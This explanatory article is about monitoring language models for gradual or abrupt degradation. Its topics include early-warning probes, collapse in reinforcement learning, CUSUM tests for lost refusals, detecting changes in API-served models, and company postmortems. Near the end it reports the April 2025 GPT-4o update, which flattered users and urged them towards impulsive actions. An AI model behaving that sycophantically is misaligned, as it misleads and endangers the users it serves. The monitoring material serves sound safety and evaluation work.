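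The alarm threshold was set on one group of replies so that at most 5% of healthy replies triggered it. The monitor then ran on new replies with the threshold fixed, and the position of the first alarm was compared with that of the first token of the loop. A language model located the loops, and people checked its labels in the test set.

The main monitors were linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the model's activations at one layer for each token. De Negri and colleagues trained them to start responding 256 tokens before a loop began. Adapted probes also use small trained add-ons in the layers below, so the text must run through those layers a second time.

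| Model and probe | Ordinary score | First alarm came before the loop | Median first alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus, plain | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus, adapted | 0.998 | 72% | 232 tokens before |
| Llama, plain | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral, plain | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral, adapted | 0.995 | 39% | 44 tokens after |

The ordinary score is the chance that the monitor rates a looping reply above a healthy one, so 1 is perfect. It doesn't measure early warning, because it uses the highest rating anywhere in the reply, which usually comes deep inside the loop. All five probes have excellent scores, but a rule that raises an alarm only when a reply reaches the length limit scores at least 0.998, and that rule can never give early warning.

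Choosing a probe by its ordinary score can give a worse early warning. Across 27 probes on Apertus, the ranking by ordinary score had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking by the share of the 256 tokens before a loop that each probe flagged. Measuring that coverage on the first set of replies predicted the later coverage ranking much better, with a correlation of 0.94.

Simpler monitors that measured repetition in the text, or the model's confidence in its next word, mostly raised their first alarm after the loop had started. Confidence rises only once the model is repeating an earlier cycle. Random alarms came before the loop 17% to 34% of the time, depending on the model, and none of the simple monitors did much better.

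The probes succeeded on Apertus and Llama, but only 20% of the plain Llama probe's first alarms came early on two sources of prompts that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training. It still caught almost every loop on those prompts. The probes may also be responding partly to length, because loops tend to start after a healthy reply would have ended.

False alarms also matter more because loops are rare. In the Apertus test set, 116 of about 3,650 replies looped. At the measured false-alarm rate of 5.6%, the plain probe would have flagged roughly 200 healthy replies and given early warning of about 76 loops. That many false alarms is tolerable if an alarm only makes the model try again, but not if someone has to investigate each one.

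### Signals during reinforcement learning

To save time, some developers have one copy of a model write practice answers while another copy learns from them. The first copy gets new weights only periodically, so the second trains on answers from a slightly outdated version of the model. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how this can make a model's reward suddenly collapse.

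One possible warning signal is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of consecutive training steps. A high value means that the steps push the weights in similar directions. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained near the boundary between stable and unstable settings, alignment first fell to the level of a stable run. In all three repeats, it rose again only close to the drop in reward. At higher learning rates, alignment stayed high for much of the run, but stable runs sometimes had high alignment early on too. An operator monitoring it would have had little warning in the borderline case and some false alarms in stable runs.

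The time of collapse was much easier to predict from the dose. For both Llama models, the number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate was always about 0.000032:

| Learning rate | Updates before collapse |
| --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | 320 |

The agreement is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest delivery of new weights, and deliveries were up to 32 updates apart. An operator would also need some failed runs to find the constant, which was twice as large for a Qwen model with different training data. The rule applies only to settings that are unstable to begin with. Four Llama runs with slightly lower learning rates passed twice their predicted collapse time without collapsing.

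A change in behaviour gave more notice in another project. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent trained to answer questions by searching for documents. About 15 training steps before the reward fell, the agent's number of search-and-read turns per question jumped. Verma suggests treating a rise to 1.5 times the normal number as a warning and immediately saving a copy of the model.

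An agent's way of working may plausibly break down before its score does, but the evidence comes from four runs of one abandoned method, and all four failed, so it has the weakness Boettiger and Hastings described. The book's summary lists one run as failed, one as unstable, one as out of memory and one as having learned nothing, but doesn't give the step at which each run's reward fell. Judging the rule would also require knowing how often the turn count rises by half in runs that go on to succeed.

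Fluctuations can peak too late to give warning. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) tracked models as they suddenly learned to solve particular maths problems. The variance in solution length peaked sharply, but at the same time as accuracy jumped. It was low when nearly every attempt failed and low again once the model had settled on one method. The yes-or-no outcome of a refusal test has a similar problem. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the refusal rate, so it peaks at 50%, when the model already fails to refuse half the requests.

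### Training on a model's own output

A model repeatedly trained on its own output can deteriorate until its language breaks down. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) looked for signs of this in small models trained on children's stories. The main signal was entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are, calculated on a fixed set of examples.

Zhang dated the warning to the first generation in which entropy had fallen to half its original value or a measure of internal change had fallen past its own threshold. Visible collapse began when perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed there. The warning came before visible collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations.

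That lead depends on the thresholds. Zhang also trained GPT-2, an older language model, on encyclopedia text, and the published figures make it possible to apply the same thresholds there:

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity | Entropy with 10% real text | Perplexity with 10% real text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
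| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without real text, entropy falls below half at generation 4, three generations before perplexity passes five times its minimum. But perplexity had already doubled by generation 4, so the drop in entropy would give no advance warning if doubling counted as the start of the collapse.

In the run with 10% real text, entropy fell below half at generation 2, but this was a false alarm because the run never collapsed. Falling entropy can also accompany healthy learning, since a model that predicts better is often more certain. Verma makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where some low-entropy runs were more accurate.

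Zhang's recovery test comes closest to measuring critical slowing down. Copies from different generations of one run received the same small amount of retraining with some real text. Their perplexity afterwards was 64 for generation 2, 57 for generation 4, 92 for generation 6 and 124 for generation 8. Recovery got harder only after generation 4, and by generation 6 a typical run had visibly collapsed. In this case, slow recovery seems to have appeared at the same time as the failure.

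### Comparing the candidates

The evidence from these experiments and from earlier sections covers several kinds of failure:

| Signal | Failure | When the signal moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average margin | Wrong answers after layer removal | Before, in one experiment |
| Drift along refusal directions | Loss of refusal in fine-tuning | Together with the failure |
| Activations read by a probe | Repetition loops | Before, in two of three models |
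| Entropy on fixed examples | Collapse from training on own output | Before, with a false alarm |
| Turns per question | Fall in an agent's reward | Before, in one set of failed runs |
| Made-up facts | Emergent misalignment | 12 to 14 steps before |
| Gradient alignment | Fall in reward | Only close to the failure |
| Gradient size | Emergent misalignment | No reliable change |

The gradient has the weakest record as an early warning. The disputed spike in its size did not mark the turn to misalignment, and its direction was a late signal in reinforcement learning. The gradient is also unavailable when an operator compresses a model or a user gradually talks it out of its trained behaviour, because neither involves training.

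Whether internal drift gives early warning depends on what the operator measures. Asif and Amiri's alignment score moved slightly faster than refusal, but refusal was already falling at the first test. In Kadadekar's compressed models, the refusal direction hardly moved even when the models had lost most of their refusals. As in the silent ecological collapses, the measure may have used the wrong combination of variables. Training a probe on real failures helps by selecting the combination, but De Negri and colleagues' results show that this combination may not work on new prompts.

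Changes in a model's output are easy to monitor and sometimes come early, as with the turn count and the made-up facts. RTSI, which uses changes in the wording of refusals, picked out compressed models that had already lost refusals. This shows that it can detect the loss, but not whether the wording changes beforehand. The same limit applies to Per-Channel Reduction, which an operator can calculate only after some refusals have flipped.

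The average margin has the strongest theoretical support, since a refusal flips when its margin reaches zero. In Shi and colleagues' layer-removal experiment, the margin kept shrinking until the collapse. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives another reason to measure it directly. Fine-tuning in that study often raised the correct word's probability steadily without ever making it more likely than a close synonym. A falling training error therefore does not show which option is more likely, or by how much. Sharp jumps in the paper's main measure came from the final step, which converts scores into probabilities, and they persisted when the researchers froze the model's word representations.

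But the paper did not test margins as a warning. The average margin can mislead when margins vary widely, because some refusals fail while the average is still high. The lowest tenth of the margins would be a better guide to the first failures. Margins would also not warn of a flip that happens because a user's argument has changed the question.

Testing margins properly would mean recording them at every step of many fine-tuning runs, including runs in which refusal survives.

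## Designing checks for gradual and for abrupt loss

No signal tested so far reliably warns of every kind of loss, so operators still depend on repeated tests of behaviour. The number of test prompts needed to detect a loss depends mainly on how large the loss is. Operators can estimate this number using the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

### Adding up small pieces of evidence

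Suppose that a model normally answers 1% of harmful test requests, and its operator wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. In the form that Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe, CUSUM has three steps:

1. Score each reply by the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome is at 2% than at 1%. An answered request scores ln(0.02/0.01), or +0.693. A refusal scores ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.010.
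2. Add the score to a running total, but never let the total fall below zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, b.

In symbols, the total after n prompts is

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + score(n))

At a failure rate of 1% the average score is negative, so the total keeps returning to zero, whereas at 2% the average is positive and the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long run of refusals would build up a large negative total, which later failures would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

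The threshold, b, controls how often false alarms occur. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), setting b = ln(γ) guarantees a mean of at least γ test prompts between false alarms. For γ = 1,000,000, the threshold is 13.8, which the total would reach after 20 failures in a row.

After a change, the total has to climb ln(γ), and its average rise per prompt is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). The delay is therefore approximately

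delay ≈ ln(γ) / KL

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the normal failure rate and p₁ the new one. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, gives his result that no other method can have a shorter worst-case delay at the same false-alarm rate, to a first approximation and for large γ.

These are the delays for a normal rate of 1% and γ = 1,000,000, with each test tuned to the rate in its row:

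| New failure rate | Prompts to detect it | Failures seen by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3,500 | 71 |
| 5% | 335 | 17 |
| 10% | 96 | 10 |
| 40% | 12 | 5 |

An operator who runs 500 test prompts a day would need a week to detect the rise to 2%, but only minutes of the next batch to detect the rise to 40%. Abrupt loss is therefore quick to detect but hard to foresee, because the failure rate stays at 1% until the drop begins, so there are no excess failures to add to the total. Slow loss takes far longer to confirm, but the model is still refusing 98% of requests when the loss is detected, and the earlier readings give some idea of the next one.

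Accepting more false alarms doesn't speed up detection much. If the check raised a false alarm every 10,000 prompts instead of every million, it would still take about 2,400 prompts to detect the rise to 2%.

One test can cover both cases if the operator tunes it to the small rise. The test for 2% would detect a jump to 40% after about 50 prompts, which is still quick, though slower than the 12 prompts the test for 40% would need. The test for 40% would be nearly useless against slow loss, because its total tends to fall whenever the failure rate is below about 12%.

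The calculation assumes that the operator knows the normal rate. If that rate is really 1.5%, the test for 2% would raise a false alarm more than once every 20,000 prompts on average, instead of once every million. Measuring a 1% rate with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 10,000 prompts. The test also needs fresh prompts. If a model always picks its top-scoring word, repeating the same 500 prompts every day will produce almost the same replies and add almost no evidence.

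### When a test finds no failures

A model that passes every prompt in a test may still fail occasionally. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. After 300 prompts without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without a failure.

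*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, warns against reading "zero events" as proof of safety and recommends considering how thorough the search for harm was. The same caution applies to a refusal test with no failures. Any limit it puts on the failure rate applies only to requests like those tested, so 3,000 refusals of plain English requests are little evidence of how a model will respond to jailbreaks or requests in Amharic.

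The limit also describes the model only as it was during the test, which may have come just before a sudden drop.

### Catching a slow decline

Suppose an operator allows each update to lower the refusal rate by at most one point compared with the previous version. Twenty updates could each pass this check and together lower the rate from 98% to 78%. If the operator instead compares each update with the original version and allows a total loss of three points, the fourth one-point drop fails the check.

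Medical regulators face the same problem with software. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied a US Food and Drug Administration proposal to let makers update an approved algorithm under rules agreed in advance. They borrow the term *bio-creep* from drug trials to describe a gradual decline through a series of approved changes. In their framework, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens the others by no more than a set margin. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a long series of updates could pass even if each improved coding a little and weakened refusal a little.

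Feng and colleagues describe two simple policies, one that compares each update with the first version and one that compares it with the current version. Neither controls the errors that build up over many tests, and policies without such control regularly led to bio-creep in simulations. Comparing each update with the first version stops the permitted losses from adding up, but each test can still pass a bad update by chance. If that chance is 5%, an operator who tests 20 unacceptable updates has a 64% chance of passing at least one. Feng and colleagues propose controlling the error rate over the whole series of tests, which largely prevented bio-creep without blocking many good updates.

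A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that such guarantees hold only if the data keep the same distribution, which is unlikely in a clinic over several years. An operator testing refusal can more easily meet this condition by always drawing prompts from the same large pool. The guarantee would be much harder to defend for live traffic.

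A trend test can find a decline that comparisons between neighbouring versions would miss. Suppose an operator tests ten successive versions on 1,000 prompts each, and the refusal rate falls by half a percentage point each time, from 98% to 93.5%. Each drop is smaller than the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring versions, so it looks like noise. The difference between the first and last versions is about five standard errors. A straight line fitted to all ten results gives even stronger evidence of a decline, with a slope about seven standard errors from zero.

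The operator also needs a limit on the accumulated change, and limiting the total loss of refusal is safer than limiting the number of training steps or the distance the weights have moved. Those two measures require no testing, but they don't capture the direction of the change, which heavily affects the damage. The limit should apply to the finished product, because a model that loses two points in fine-tuning may lose another two when the operator compresses it.

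Long conversations are harder to monitor because there may be no healthy period to compare with. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance declined from the first turn, so the supposedly normal stretch already contained some of the loss. The researchers then removed this background decline and tested alarm rules they had developed on GPT-4o-mini. A CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with a Llama model and 1 of 18 with a Gemma model. A simple threshold on another measure caught 11 and 16 respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that weren't drifting. An operator should therefore set thresholds separately for each model and use the model's performance in a new conversation as the baseline. The first lapse in each conversation is also worth recording, since the average can hide it.

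### Catching a sudden one

Scheduled testing suits gradual loss. But compression or a new serving program can remove refusals in one step, so the operator also needs to test after every change to the weights, file format or serving software. These tests should use the exact file and program that will serve users.

This test can be small. Suppose the operator sends 20 harmful requests and blocks the release if the model answers three or more. At the normal failure rate of 1%, this would wrongly block about one release in 1,000. If the failure rate had jumped to 40%, the test would miss it about four times in 1,000. Because the test is so small, the operator can repeat it with a separate set of 20 requests for each language, standing instruction and prompt format that matters. This variety is important because a loss can appear under only one condition, as when GPT-4o misbehaved mainly on questions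 that resembled its insecure-code training. To detect a smaller loss, the operator needs a larger test and a way to separate real changes from ordinary churn, such as Kaya's comparison with an 8-bit copy.

During fine-tuning, how often to test depends on how many steps the drop takes. In the invented run it took about 220 steps, so testing every 50 steps would give about four readings during the drop. In Qi and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning it took about four steps, so the model would have to be tested at every step. An operator who doesn't know how long the drop will take can save copies of the model often and test at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Twelve tests reach step 2,048, and most of them fall near the start, where several experiments found the greatest damage.

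Testing only up to the planned dose doesn't show how close the drop is. To find out, the operator can deliberately overdo the change on a spare copy. Suppose the plan for the invented model was to stop at 1,000 steps, where it still refuses about 98% of requests. The operator trains the spare copy for 2,900 steps, saves it every 100, and searches for the first saved version that refuses less than 90% of requests:

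| Test | Step | Refusal rate | Where to look next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,900 | 8% | Earlier |
| 2 | 1,500 | 32% | Earlier |
| 3 | 700 | 98% | Later |
| 4 | 1,100 | 97% | Later |
| 5 | 1,300 | 94% | Later |
| 6 | 1,400 | 74% | Found |

The search locates the drop at about 1.4 times the planned dose, using six tests instead of 29. Whether that is far enough above the planned dose depends on how much the point where the drop occurs varies, so it would be sensible to repeat this at least once with the training data in a different order. The search also assumes that refusal only ever falls, so it could miss a temporary dip like those in some of Wang and colleagues' runs.

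For compression, the operator can test one or two settings below the planned one. Testing Gemma 2 at 2 bits would have revealed the collapse, even though its cache looked safe at 3 bits. The test should apply a stronger version of the planned change, because a model that tolerates random noise may still lose the behaviour abruptly with a little more fine-tuning. A shrinking refusal margin could reveal the same danger with less testing, if it proves to be a reliable early warning.

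Staged release limits the harm from whatever these tests miss. The operator sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches it, and then either increases the share or returns everyone to the old version. Each stage has to last long enough for the monitor to detect the change that matters. If the concern is a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a stage that yields 500 scored harmful requests provides only a seventh of the number needed. Ordinary users send few harmful requests, so the operator should also send test prompts through the new version during each stage. Quick rollback requires keeping the old weights, settings and serving software ready to run.

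### Noticing that a served model has changed

A business that uses someone else's model through a programming interface can't test after every change unless it knows when changes happen, and providers don't always announce them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a very cheap way to detect these changes.

One monitoring method sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the top candidates for that token. These log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because servers process requests in batches and on different hardware. The method therefore averages each candidate's log-probability over a set of requests, does the same for a later set, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

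To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open models by fine-tuning, pruning and adding noise in graded amounts. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because it changed the weights much less. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a short algebra exam, which was also slightly less accurate.

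They then tracked 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only when the difference between neighbouring windows of 24 readings was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them involved models with openly available weights. Nobody confirmed any of the changes. Two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply.

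In February 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reported in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers, supplied log-probabilities. They introduced a test that needs only the model's output. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the top two tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with randomness turned off, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, because of tiny numerical differences between requests. A very small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

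One method applies the margin account by choosing decisions with almost no margin. It tries many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. That is more than log-probability tracking costs, but about a thirtieth of the cost of the best earlier test that used output alone. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

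Neither tool shows whether a change is harmful, so a faulty update and a safety improvement could set off the same alarm. One of the 37 alarms in the first study probably came from a superficial change to how the provider split text into tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. The tools also check only the first token, so they can miss a change that affects later parts of a reply. Their best use is to trigger a refusal test, which the customer can run once after each alarm instead of every day.

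CUSUM's usual calculations treat replies as independent, which is a problem for monitoring live conversations, where one reply influences the next. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes scoring each interaction for properties such as refusal and looking for a change in the scores given everything that came before. An alarm could lead to human review, a switch to a fallback system or the suspension of one feature. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments.

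*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) objects that classical methods need to know how the data behaved before the change, or assume a simple form for it. The objection is weaker for a refusal test, where the outcome is yes or no, than for free-form text. The alternative is to treat monitoring as betting. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets part of it that something has changed. If nothing has, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, so the operator can check it after every reply. CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm, and it controls only how often that happens.

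Checking an ordinary test after every reply does not protect against false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a standard test on a rolling window, repeated with each new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li also addresses the possibility that the judge has changed instead of the model. Many monitors use another company's language model as the judge, and an update to the judge can look like a loss of quality in the monitored model. To tell the two apart, the current judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of replies that people have already labelled. Only a change in the judge can change those scores. When the judge's version changed, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. It was right in 110 of 120 runs when the judge was given a stricter prompt, which was a harder case.

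### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Two companies have published accounts of failures that their checks missed. Neither account involves a loss of refusals, but both show how tests like these can miss problems.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

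OpenAI's account would be consistent with several small changes together using up the model's margin against sycophancy. But OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before or after the changes, so we can't tell from the account whether it rose gradually or jumped. The account does show why an operator should test the combined model as well as each change.

The update passed its automated tests, and a small group of users liked it in a trial comparison with the old version. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. The trial was a form of staged release, and it failed because its measure of success was whether users liked the model, and users may like a sycophantic model.

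OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear to the company. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

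### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic's failure took much longer to find. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run its Claude models. In one, which began on 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic balancing on 29 August made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests.

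Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token. An earlier workaround had hidden this second fault until engineers removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. The company's regular evaluations hadn't shown the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the cause. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Nobody immediately connected the rise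 in complaints with the traffic change.

The CUSUM formula helps explain the delay. Suppose 1% of healthy replies fail a quality test and every misrouted reply fails it. With γ = 1,000,000, detecting the fault would take about 5,400 test prompts when it affected 0.8% of requests, and about 42 when it affected 16%. If only one misrouted reply in ten failed the test, the 5,400 would rise to about 540,000. A test of ordinary size could not have detected the fault in early August unless it was much more sensitive to the damage. By the end of the month, a small test could have detected it if the prompts had gone through the same routing as users' requests.

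The routing was also "sticky", meaning that if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones would probably go there too. The average share of bad requests therefore understated how badly some users were affected. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. A monitor that grouped results by server or by user would have had a stronger signal than one that tracked only the overall average.

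Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve the public. Another series of problems still followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three changes in its products. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and took more than a week to find.

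The third was an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm. After the release, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and will add waiting periods and gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.
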